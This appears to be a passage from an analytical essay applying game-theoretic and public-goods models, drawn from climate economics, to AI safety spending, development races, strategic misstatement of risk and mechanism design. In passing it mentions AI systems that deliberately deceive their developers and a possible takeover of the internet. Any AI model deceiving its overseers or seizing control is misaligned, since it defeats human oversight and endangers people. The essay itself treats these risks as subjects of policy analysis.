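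In Nutz and Stebegg's model, uncertainty can also increase contributions. A firm that thinks a given amount of carbon is equally likely to cause 1 degree or 3 degrees of warming acts as if it were sure of about 2.24 degrees, rather than the average of 2. This is because the tax bill rises with the square of the warming, which gives the worse case more weight. The effect does not occur in the example of A and B, where the loss is fixed at 100 and only the average probability matters. If the damage from AI grew faster than the underlying problem, an unsure actor would have reason to do more than one that was confident of the same average. Nutz and Stebegg accept that their model does not suit a rapid, very large climate event, so it may be a poor guide to a sudden AI catastrophe.

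Other researchers assume that one actor's contribution encourages others to contribute. In a climate model by Galanis et al. (2025), countries decide in each period whether to reduce emissions, influenced by how many others are doing so. A high level of global action lasts only if countries' preferences for action are similar and peer pressure is strong. Those preferences depend on income inequality, vulnerability to damage and domestic politics, so the model does not isolate the effect of different risk estimates. But it suggests that a sceptic can do more harm when actors imitate one another, because each refusal weakens the pressure on everyone else.

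In September 2026, AI companies seemed to be copying one another's safety contributions more than using them as a reason to do less. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to admit them too. In the voluntary-contribution model, Anthropic's commitment would have given OpenAI less reason to do so. But the companies may be less willing to copy one another when a contribution means giving up a profitable product.

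### Governments that doubt a catastrophe

Kiseleva (2016), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Climate Catastrophes*, distinguishes three kinds of policy maker. Strong sceptics deny both that people are changing the climate and that a climate catastrophe is possible. Weak sceptics accept that industrial emissions cause warming but deny that it could be catastrophic. Science-based policy makers accept both claims. Each government chooses how much to cut its emissions and how much to adapt to a warmer climate, and total emissions then determine what happens to the climate.

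Kiseleva argues that the world can avoid a climate catastrophe even if every policy maker is a sceptic. Whether it does depends on factors such as the costs of pollution and adaptation, and the result does not imply that sceptical governments will usually succeed. Weak sceptics have a clear reason to act, because reducing emissions also prevents ordinary climate damage.

An AI policy maker could also be a weak sceptic, who dismisses the risk of human extinction but worries about fraud, cyberattacks and unreliable products. Suppose B puts the risk of catastrophe at zero but expects to lose 9 from ordinary AI accidents. If the same safety effort prevents both kinds of harm in equal proportion, B provides ln 9 of effort. This leaves 11.1% of the catastrophic risk, less than remained when A acted out of concern about catastrophe.

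The argument depends on how well the same measures work against both ordinary and catastrophic harms. Containing AI agents more securely would help against both an ordinary hacking incident and a takeover of the internet. But filters that stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would do little about a system that deliberately deceives its developers. The overlap is more direct in climate policy, because the emissions that cause ordinary damage also bring a catastrophic shift closer.

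### When the smallest contribution decides

In the cases so far, A could make up for B's inaction, but A can't do this with a weakest-link good. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with a circular island where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a citizen gains nothing by building higher than the lowest dike.

Suppose that A and B each pay 1 per unit of effort and that the smaller effort determines how much risk remains. B will not go beyond ln 2, because further effort would cost more than it is worth to B. A would like to reach ln 8 but gains nothing by exceeding B's effort. In the best equilibrium, each therefore contributes ln 2, which leaves 50% of the risk. Raising A's estimate to 20% or 50% would not change this.

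Convergence of the two estimates now helps. If both move to 5%, each actor is willing to contribute up to ln 5 units of effort, and 20% of the risk remains. This is also the best joint choice, because a further unit of protection requires effort from both actors and so costs 2, against a joint valuation of 10. The table compares the two kinds of good at a constant cost per unit of effort.

| Estimates | Risk left when efforts add up | Risk left when the smaller effort decides, at best |
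|---|---|---|
| A at 8%, B at 2% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Both at 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Both at 8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A weakest-link good has many equilibria. If A expects B to do nothing, A does nothing either, and B then has no reason to start. Both would prefer to do more together, but each needs assurance that the other will. Agreeing about the risk raises the level of effort they can reach, but they still need that assurance to reach it.

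Barrett's single-best-effort good, which Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, is the other extreme. In the example, A alone provides ln 8 and leaves 12.5% of the risk, as it does when efforts add up. The two cases differ once B also accepts the 8% estimate, because A and B can't split the work when two half-sized efforts give only half-sized protection. One of them has to do all of it, and each would prefer that the other did. While B was a sceptic, it was clear that A would have to act.

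### Which safety contributions are of which kind

Barrett's scheme, as AI Impacts describes it, also indicates what countries must decide together for each kind of good. The table adds AI examples and the estimate with the most influence when actors stand to lose equal amounts.

| Kind of good | AI example | Whose estimate matters most | What countries have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Hours of independent testing, numbers of incident reports | The highest if effort has a constant cost, or everyone's if its cost rises | What each actor must do to reach the overall goal |
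| Single best effort | A reliable method for detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models | The highest | What to do and who pays |
| Weakest link | Protecting the most capable models from theft | The lowest | Universal minimum standards |
| Mutual restraint | Not releasing a dangerous system | The lowest | What everyone must refrain from doing |

Barrett's weakest-link examples include securing nuclear materials and registering ships in countries with lax rules. Both have close parallels in AI. A thief needs only one poorly guarded copy of a powerful model, and a developer that dislikes strict testing rules could move to a country without them. Barrett expects enforcement to be difficult for every kind of good in the table except the single best effort, which the provider normally wants to make anyway.

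Some safety measures fall into more than one category. Research on a safety technique is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to discover it. Once the research is published, adoption is a weakest-link good, because the technique protects people only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it. A worried laboratory can pay for the research alone, but it cannot make a sceptical rival pay to apply the results.

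A developer's capability also matters. A small firm with lax security does not determine how safe the world is if its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. It becomes a weak link only when its models are capable enough to cause one, so the number of actors whose risk estimates matter grows as the technology spreads.

AI Impacts also draws on Barrett's account of nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, although some could have gained a military advantage by doing so. A strong taboo developed, partly because governments understood how serious nuclear war would be. AI Impacts suggests that a similar taboo could develop around AI if every power seeking the technology understood its effects equally well. On this view, differing beliefs about AI risk make restraint harder even where they do little harm to research.

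### When any one actor can release a system

The restraint problem is worse when a single release is enough to expose everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in their 2016 article *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but each judges independently whether an action would be beneficial, and any one of them can take it. The group will act too often, because the member with the most favourable view of the action decides.

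Suppose that a new AI system would bring A and B benefits worth 8 in total, and a catastrophe would cost them 200 in total. A thinks releasing the system has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, so A expects a loss of 16 and would not release it. B puts the chance at 2%, expects a loss of 4, and releases the system even after considering everybody's interests. If both put the chance at 5%, they would expect a loss of 10 and neither would release it. Converging on a shared estimate therefore prevents the release, although it also reduced A's safety spending.

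The chance that someone releases a dangerous system grows with the number of developers able to build it. Suppose that a system is too dangerous to release and that each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. With one developer, the chance of a release is 10%. With five it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%, even though each developer is as careful as before. In reality, developers share evidence and methods, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes and the chance rises more slowly.

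Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that actors in this position give some weight to what the others think. A developer that alone considers a system safe should ask why its rivals have held back, since the most likely explanation may be that it is mistaken. This advice is weaker when rivals have held back for commercial reasons or could not build the system, because their inaction is then little evidence of danger.

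Requiring every developer's consent would create the opposite problem, because the most worried developer would decide and the group would forgo safe systems. Requiring a majority, or approval from a body that has seen all the evidence, would make the outcome depend less on a single extreme estimate.

The article also assumes that everyone cares equally about the common good, but companies may count only their own losses. If B received all of the 8 in benefits and counted only its own loss of 100, it would release the system at any risk estimate below 8%, whereas an actor that counted both losses would release it only below 4%. Competition to be first gives companies another reason to release early.

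## When confidence in one's own safety speeds up a race

Safety work costs a developer money, and in a race it also takes time and computing power that the developer could have used to get ahead of its rivals. If it falls behind, a rival takes the prize. In the examples so far, greater fear of a catastrophe never led an actor to do less for safety. In a race, the same fear can lead an actor to launch its system sooner if it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

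### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.

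A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1, skill varies between 0 and 1, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

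In this model, if the two teams at enmity 1 learn each other's skill, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) found that this result holds only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because actors who discover they are far apart compete less. In the paper's model, the losers' systems can also cause harm. The more the total risk depends on the losers' precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each actor free-rides on the others' safety spending.

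### Disagreement about how hard safety is

The teams in these models agree about how much protection their precautions give. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers can disagree about this. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, and a disaster harms all of them. A cautious developer thinks safety takes a lot of computing power, while a confident one thinks a small amount has already made its system safe, so it can put more into performance.

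The researchers asked which developer an outsider, such as a government, should help with cheaper computing power. In their example, one developer knows how productive safety work is, its rival overestimates it, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power for one of them. If the rival's overestimate is large enough, subsidising the cautious developer is safer than subsidising the rival. If their estimates are closer, subsidising the rival may be safer, and subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious often reduces safety.

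Jensen and his colleagues explain why subsidizing the cautious developer can backfire in a related case, where developers differ in how much they fear a disaster. The subsidy makes the cautious developer a stronger competitor, so the other one cuts its precautions to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the cuts. Subsidizing the reckless developer instead relieves the pressure on it, while the cautious one gives up less safety to compete.

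A very large subsidy to a single developer avoids the problem, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. In the model, this can make the chance of disaster as small as the outsider likes, provided the developer values performance only as a means of winning.

The finding about much more cautious developers holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. The researchers checked it by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

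### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two actors that are close to launching a dangerous system. One becomes the leader by launching first, and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of launching, D each actor's loss in a catastrophe and π the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes the whole prize:

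launching first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I

following is worth −(1 − π)D

The follower gets no prize and spends nothing, but it also suffers the catastrophe. The same loss appears in both lines, so it cancels out when an actor compares them. The actor launches if πV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that V is 6, I is 5 and π is 0.9. If D is 10, launching is worth −0.6 and following is worth −1. If D is 1,000, launching is worth −99.6 and following is worth −100. Launching is better than following by 0.4 in both cases, although each actor would be better off if nobody launched.

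Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which an actor launches even though it expects to lose by doing so. When the damage from a catastrophe, D, is 10, the region runs from a prize of about 5.6 to about 6.7. When D is 100, it extends to 16.7. A greater catastrophe therefore does not stop the launch, and it widens the range of prizes for which launching is a mistake for both actors.

Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country can avoid retaliation by not attacking, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting offers no protection because the rival launches anyway.

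### The saviour premium

Tan then lets an actor believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. The advantage of launching over following becomes:

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term, the "saviour premium", is the loss that the actor expects to prevent by launching before its less careful rival. It grows with the size of the catastrophe and the actor's confidence in itself.

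In a case with a slightly smaller prize, V is 5, I is 5 and D is 10. The actor thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Launching is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 5 = −1.5 and waiting is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2, so the actor launches.

| What the actor believes | Launching is worth | Waiting is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own system 90% safe, rival's 80% | −1.5 | −2 | Launch |
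| Both 90% safe | −1.5 | −1 | Wait |
| Both 80% safe | −3 | −2 | Wait |

An actor with nothing to lose in a catastrophe would also wait, because the prize alone does not cover the cost of launching. At a D of 50, the premium is 5, which covers the full cost, so the actor would launch even if the prize were worthless. This reverses the pattern in the voluntary-contribution model, where the actor with the most to lose did most of the safety work.

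The rival may hold the same belief in reverse. Each then puts its own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, and both launch as soon as they can. They could agree that the average risk in the industry is 15% and still race, because they disagree about whose system is safer. At least one of them is wrong. If they agreed that both systems were 90% safe, or both 80%, neither would launch. (Tan likens the premium to the unilateralist's curse.)

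Tan also argues that a "warning shot", an accident short of a catastrophe, would not slow the race and could speed it up, because it would make actors expect a larger loss. But an accident can also change how safe actors think their own or a rival's system is. If an accident in its own laboratory lowers an actor's confidence in itself from 90% to 80%, the premium disappears and the actor waits. If the accident happens to the rival, and the actor concludes that the rival's system is only 70% safe, the premium doubles. The same accident could therefore slow the company that had it and speed up competitors that think it could not happen to them.

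### If the rival might hold back

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to launch. In the case where V is 6 and both systems are 90% safe, suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival will never launch if the actor waits. With D at 10, waiting is worth −0.95 and launching −0.6, so the actor still launches. With D at 100, waiting is worth −9.5 and launching −9.6, so the actor waits.

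The more confident an actor is in its own safety, the more it can doubt that its rival will launch and still have the saviour premium justify launching. Suppose the catastrophe is so large that nothing else matters, and the actor puts its rival's risk at 20%. If it puts its own risk at 10%, it launches when it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If it puts its own risk at 1%, that threshold falls to 5%. A very confident actor can therefore justify racing against a rival that will probably hold back.

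Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side expects the other to continue. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also suggests that expectations about rivals matter a great deal. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback.

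Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. The experiment did not test the cancellation effect, because the risk fell only on the player who took it. The analysis of opponents' behaviour was exploratory and came after the data had failed to support the planned hypotheses.

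Tan's model also ends with the first launch. If the rival launches later anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Launching first then raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 28%. The actor's belief that it is safer justifies launching only if winning stops the rival or makes the rival's system safer.

The winner-take-all assumption affects a worried actor's decision less than a greedy one's. In the example with a prize of 5, the actor would wait if the follower could expect about 6% of the prize. With D at 100, it would launch even if the two shared the prize equally. Tan proposes prize-sharing and liability as remedies, but sharing does little to restrain an actor that mainly wants to prevent its rival's mistake.

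Tan also assumes that both actors lose the same amount. The cancellation doesn't depend on this, but it does require each actor's loss to be the same whoever causes the catastrophe. One actor could lose 10 and the other 1,000, and if their systems were equally safe, neither loss would affect the decision.

### When a pause serves an actor's own interest

Tan's result concerns what an actor should do once its rival is committed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) uses a simple game to examine whether either should start at all. Two players each decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A player that begins gains 1, and its decision reduces each player's payoff by r.

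If the dangers add up, a player gains 1 − r by beginning, whatever the other does. When r is 1/4, both begin and benefit. When r is 3/4, both begin and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, neither begins.

A second attempt at recursive self-improvement may not add to the danger, because the process may be either safe for everyone or disastrous whoever tries it. In that case, with r at 3/2, each player holds back if the other does and begins if the other begins. Conitzer compares this with neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well light them too, but both would prefer that neither did.

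Conitzer gives both players the same r, but a difference between them could start the race. If one player puts r at 1/4 and the other at 3/2, the first begins whatever the other does. If a second racer adds to the danger, the worried player stays out. If it doesn't, the worried player expects −1/2 from joining and −3/2 from staying out, so it joins. One player who sincerely doubts the danger can then draw in another that would have held back if its rival had been equally worried.

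Other researchers have found conditions under which restraint is stable. Tan summarises *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, as showing that mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state with good reason to race must believe that superintelligence is immensely powerful, and that this belief also makes the race extremely dangerous. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it could rely on the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms pause while their capabilities are only a little beyond what they can make safe but race once the gap is large, and greater danger favours pausing.

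Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how high the perceived cost must be. Two countries each choose to race, with a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, or to pause. C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. With p for the 15% risk and u for the uncertainty about who would win, equally capable countries pause under these conditions:

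if the rival also pauses: C ≥ (W / 2p) × (1 − e^(−p/u)) − 1

even if the rival races: C ≥ ((1 − p)W / 2p) × (e^(p/u) − 1) − 1

The table gives the results for the three sets of values that the researchers illustrate.

| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (u = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (u = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
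| Loser keeps 30%, low uncertainty (u = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each country pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. The cost matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a country that pauses can still win, and its win is then certain to be safe. Assuming certain safety is generous, since a real pause would not remove all the danger. A less effective pause would need a higher C to justify it.

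Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their thresholds show how such beliefs could cause a race. For the first row of the table, suppose that country A puts C at 5 and country B puts it at 1. B races whatever A does. A would pause if B did, but since B races, A does too. A would pause alone only if it put C above 8.9, meaning that it thought losing control was about nine times as bad as winning safely was good.

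Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about AI has risen. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence shows more concern, but not that any government's estimate of the risk has passed a threshold. Tan interprets the same period differently, observing that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. Two of Roussel's co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can check the formulas themselves, but the affiliation is a reason to be cautious about the more hopeful interpretation of the polls.

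### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

AI lab leaders have given reasons for competing that resemble the saviour premium. According to Tan, Amodei has argued that Anthropic must reach the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described American-led AI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, summarises the usual argument that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

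In its strongest form, the argument does not require the careful developer to launch first. Rivals will build powerful systems whether or not it takes part, so staying out would cause it to lose its influence while reducing the danger only a little. Some safety research needs access to the most capable models. Rivals may also copy a leading company's precautions, as OpenAI did with embedded evaluators. A careful developer with a clear lead can also use some of that lead to work on safety, an idea that both Armstrong and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues give some support.

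In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually increases the danger, and a leader takes fewer precautions when a competitor is close behind. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a slightly more careful developer can make things worse. The case for a careful developer joining the race is therefore strongest when it is much more careful than its rivals or far ahead of them. A company that is only a little more careful than its rivals and level with them may do more harm by keeping the race close than good by setting an example.

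A company also cannot easily tell whether it is more careful than its rivals. Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified competing by pointing to the shortcomings of others, and they cannot all be running the safest laboratory. A company knows its own precautions in detail but sees only part of its rivals', so it can easily overrate the difference. Conitzer recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". His opinion does not settle which company is safer. Evaluators working inside several companies could provide a better comparison.

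The claim that rivals will go ahead regardless is weaker when every company makes it about the others. It is more plausible about a rival government that has rejected any slowdown than about a company that has publicly offered to coordinate. Geoffrey Irving thinks the companies could stop unilaterally and disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a developer that is right about its rivals has no reason to choose racing over a joint halt that it could verify. In the example with a prize of 5, launching first is worth −1.5 to the careful actor, while the outcome where nobody launches is worth 0. A developer that would reject such a halt must think the prize is worth the danger even without a rival, and it would have to defend that view separately.

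## Stating a lower or higher estimate than one holds

So far A and B have acted on the estimates they really hold. But developers and governments know only the estimates that others state, and the estimate an actor states can affect how much it has to pay. If a regulator charges each company for testing according to how worried it seems, every company has a reason to seem less worried than it is.

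Strategic optimism means stating a lower risk estimate than one holds in order to shift costs to others. Strategic pessimism means stating a higher one for the same purpose, for example to persuade a government to restrict a rival. Both differ from honest error, as when a company believes the risk is 1% and says so but the true risk is 10%. If the company believed the risk was 10% and said 1% to shift costs, it would be a strategic optimist even if 1% later proved correct. To prove insincerity, critics therefore need evidence of what the actor believed when it spoke, not just evidence that the estimate was wrong.

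Some people misstate a risk for other reasons, as when an official plays down a danger to prevent panic. People who sincerely hold an estimate that happens to suit them are not misstating it.

### The gain from understating

The economist Paul Samuelson explained in 1954 that people have an incentive to understate how much they want a public good, because they get it anyway, whereas a shopper who pretends not to want bread goes without it. He concluded that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", in a passage quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017).

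Suppose A and B ask a joint body to organise their safety work. As before, removing the risk is worth 8 to A and 2 to B, and each unit of effort costs 1. The body asks each what removing the risk is worth to them, and A answers truthfully. The body then chooses the level of effort that would be best for A and B together if the declared values were correct, and splits the cost in proportion to those values.

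| | B declares 2 | B declares 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | ln 10, or 2.30 | ln 8, or 2.08 |
| Risk left | 10% | 12.5% |
| B pays | 0.46 | 0 |
| B's benefit after paying | 1.34 | 1.75 |
| A's benefit after paying | 5.36 | 4.92 |

If B is honest, its expected loss falls from 2 to 0.2 and it pays 0.46. If it claims there is no risk, it pays nothing and its expected loss still falls to 0.25. B therefore gains 0.41 by lying, and A loses slightly more than that. The outcome is the same as when A and B contributed voluntarily, so the body has achieved nothing.

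A worried actor can gain by understating too. If B declared its true value of 2, A would do best to declare about 4.3 instead of its true 8. If both actors value removing the risk at 5 and each declares whatever serves it best, both declare about 2.1. The body then leaves 24% of the risk, more than the 20% left when they contributed voluntarily. Declaring a higher value raises both the total effort and the actor's share of its cost, so under this scheme an actor pays more for declaring honestly than for doing some of the work itself.

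*Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1977) uses the term "Lindahl government" for a body that chooses the best level of a public good if everyone reports truthfully, but that has no way of checking the reports.

### The gain from overstating

A has no reason to exaggerate when its share of the cost rises with its declared value, but it does when the body splits the cost equally. A then pays only half the price of each unit of effort and wants a total of ln 16, while B wants only ln 4. B declares 0, A declares 16, and the body leaves 6.25% of the risk. That is more safety than their true valuations justify, and B pays for half of it. B's benefit after paying is 0.49, compared with 0.65 if both had been honest, while A's is 6.11 instead of 6.05.

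Safety rules can reward exaggeration in a similar way. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million on testing. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue, but a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. The large company could profit from the law even if it thought the tests were pointless, because the cost would drive out some of its competitors. Critics call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulators to serve the industry's interests.

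### What unverifiable statements can still reveal

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. A bare claim that the risk is 5% is close to cheap talk, but it can still be informative if the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap.

Suppose a company knows how risky its new system is, while a regulator knows only that the risk is between 0% and 20%, with every value equally likely. The regulator sets rules as strict as the expected risk warrants. The company wants rules suited to a risk 2 percentage points lower than the true one.

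The regulator can't trust exact figures, because a company that knew the risk was 12% would say 10%. But the company can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 14%. If it says "below", the regulator assumes an average of 7%, and if it says "above", 17%. A company whose true risk is 16% wants rules suited to 14%, and since 17% is closer to that than 7%, it truthfully says "above". A company whose true risk is 10% wants rules suited to 8%, so it truthfully says "below".

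In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, a speaker in this kind of exchange reveals at most which part of the range the truth lies in. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less the speaker can reveal. If the company in the example wanted the rules to be 5 or more points looser, no dividing line would work and the regulator would learn nothing.

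Even when informative talk is possible, the listener may ignore everything the speaker says, and the speaker may then say anything. Wolitzky (2024) calls this a "babbling equilibrium" in *Cheap Talk* and notes that every cheap-talk game has one. In some games it is the only equilibrium, for example when the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is. So a developer that would oppose safety rules at any level of risk can't reassure anyone by saying that the risk is low. Its claim would be more believable if it would want strict rules when it thought the risk was high.

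*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the opposite extreme, in which speakers can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. An AI company's stated estimate is nearly impossible to check, but outside evaluators can examine its test results. If the company publishes favourable results and withholds others, the regulator can also draw conclusions from what is missing.

### Schemes that reward honesty

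In the early 1970s, the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised schemes under which nobody gains by misstating a valuation. Each participant pays for the effect its declared valuation has on the others.

For example, when B declares its true value of 2, the body raises total effort from ln 8 to ln 10. The extra effort costs 0.223 and is worth 0.200 to A, so B pays 0.023, the net burden its declaration places on A. The extra protection is worth 0.050 to B, so B gains 0.027 by telling the truth rather than declaring 0. If B exaggerated and declared 4, it would pay 0.072 for extra protection worth 0.083 to it, and its gain would shrink to 0.011.

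By the same rule, A pays 0.81, so together they pay 0.83 for a programme that costs 2.30, and the body must find the other 1.47. It could charge B a fixed fee, but B would leave if the fee exceeded 0.027, because A would then protect it for free. If A had to cover the remainder, it would gain by declaring about 5.2 instead of 8, so declaring honestly would no longer be its best choice.

Groves and Ledyard designed a scheme that balances its budget and still leads to an efficient result. They didn't suggest it would be practical to use directly, although small groups in Vernon Smith's experiments quickly reached the best outcome with a simpler version. Their scheme also relies on a government that can tax people whether or not they want to take part.

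No authority can tax sovereign states in this way. Baliga and Maskin (2002), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, show why this matters with an example of communities that share a pollution problem. Suppose there are five identical communities, and reducing pollution by r is worth √r to each and costs r in total. Together they do best with a reduction of 6.25, which leaves each better off by 1.25 if they split the cost equally. But if one stays out and the other four choose their best plan, the reduction is 4, and the outsider gains 2 and pays nothing. Every community has this incentive to stay out, so the agreement collapses. Baliga and Maskin conclude that a coercive authority has to impose a solution.

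Another scheme is designed for participants who know each other's valuations when the authority doesn't. It may suit AI companies, which could learn each other's valuations as staff move between them. One participant declares its valuation, and the other may challenge it. After a challenge, the first participant pays a fine and chooses between two options designed so that its choice shows whether the challenger was right. The challenger receives a reward if it was right and pays a fine if it was wrong. When the fines are large enough, everyone does best by telling the truth from the start. But this scheme too requires someone with the power to collect the fines.

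In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman study agreements that countries are free to refuse. The best scheme in their model has to balance getting enough effort from the countries that join against persuading countries to ratify at all. A simple menu of options comes close to this scheme, but they warn that weak enforcement could still lead countries to carry on as usual.

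These schemes usually assume that each participant knows what the public good is worth to it, which may not be true of AI safety. A's valuation of safety work may depend on evidence that only B has, such as B's test results. B's declaration can then change how much safety work A wants as well as what A pays, and a scheme that ignores this may no longer reward truthful declarations.

### Appointing someone who cares less

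A country can gain from strategic optimism without anyone saying anything false, by appointing a negotiator who sincerely thinks the danger is small and letting other countries respond.

*Strategic Delegation and Non-cooperative International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2015) analyses this for two countries that limit their carbon emissions. In each country a principal, such as the voters or the parliament, chooses an agent, such as the government or the environment minister, who decides how many emission permits to issue. If one country's agent issues more, the other's responds by issuing fewer, so each principal has a reason to choose an agent who cares less about climate damage than the principal does. Both countries would be better off if both chose agents who shared their principals' views, but neither gains by doing so alone.

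The same can happen with safety work. Suppose that two countries each value removing the risk at 5 and that effort g costs g²/2, as in the earlier example with rising costs. If both governments act on that valuation, 17.5% of the risk remains and each country's net benefit is 3.75. If one appoints a delegate who values removing the risk at only 2.4, its net benefit rises to 3.82 and the other's falls to 3.40, because the other country does more to compensate. If both choose delegates strategically, each appoints one who values removing the risk at about 2.9, leaving 24% of the risk and reducing each country's net benefit to 3.54.

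Negotiating a treaty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, found that voters may support candidates who care less about the environment than the voters themselves do. In the extreme case of fully global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and the treaty has no effect. But *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* finds that when two countries are unequal, one elects a greener government than its median voter and the other a less green one, and the treaty still reduces pollution more than no cooperation would. Habla and Winkler cite work by Bård Harstad in which a more progressive delegate is more likely to be included in the majority coalition, which can make such a delegate worth choosing.

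Strategic delegation is hard to detect because the delegate believes what they say. A government that sends a sceptic to negotiate about AI may be trying to make other countries do more, or it may agree with the sceptic.

### Exxon's private and public projections

Direct evidence of a gap between private and public estimates is rare, but researchers have found some in the oil industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares what Exxon's scientists predicted about climate change with what happened and with what the company told the public.

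The researchers searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these documents contained 16 separate temperature projections, and 12 of the projections came from models Exxon's scientists had built or run. They compared each projection with observed temperatures up to 2019, or up to the projection's final year if that was earlier.

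Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were consistent with the warming that followed. When the researchers counted each graph or table as a single projection, 10 of 12 (83%) were consistent. The projections showed average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, similar to those of independent scientists. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

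Lee Raymond, then Exxon's chief executive, said in 1999 that projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation", according to Fortune (2023). In 2005 he said the science could not yet determine whether humans were causing the warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still cited uncertainty about its principal causes in 2013.

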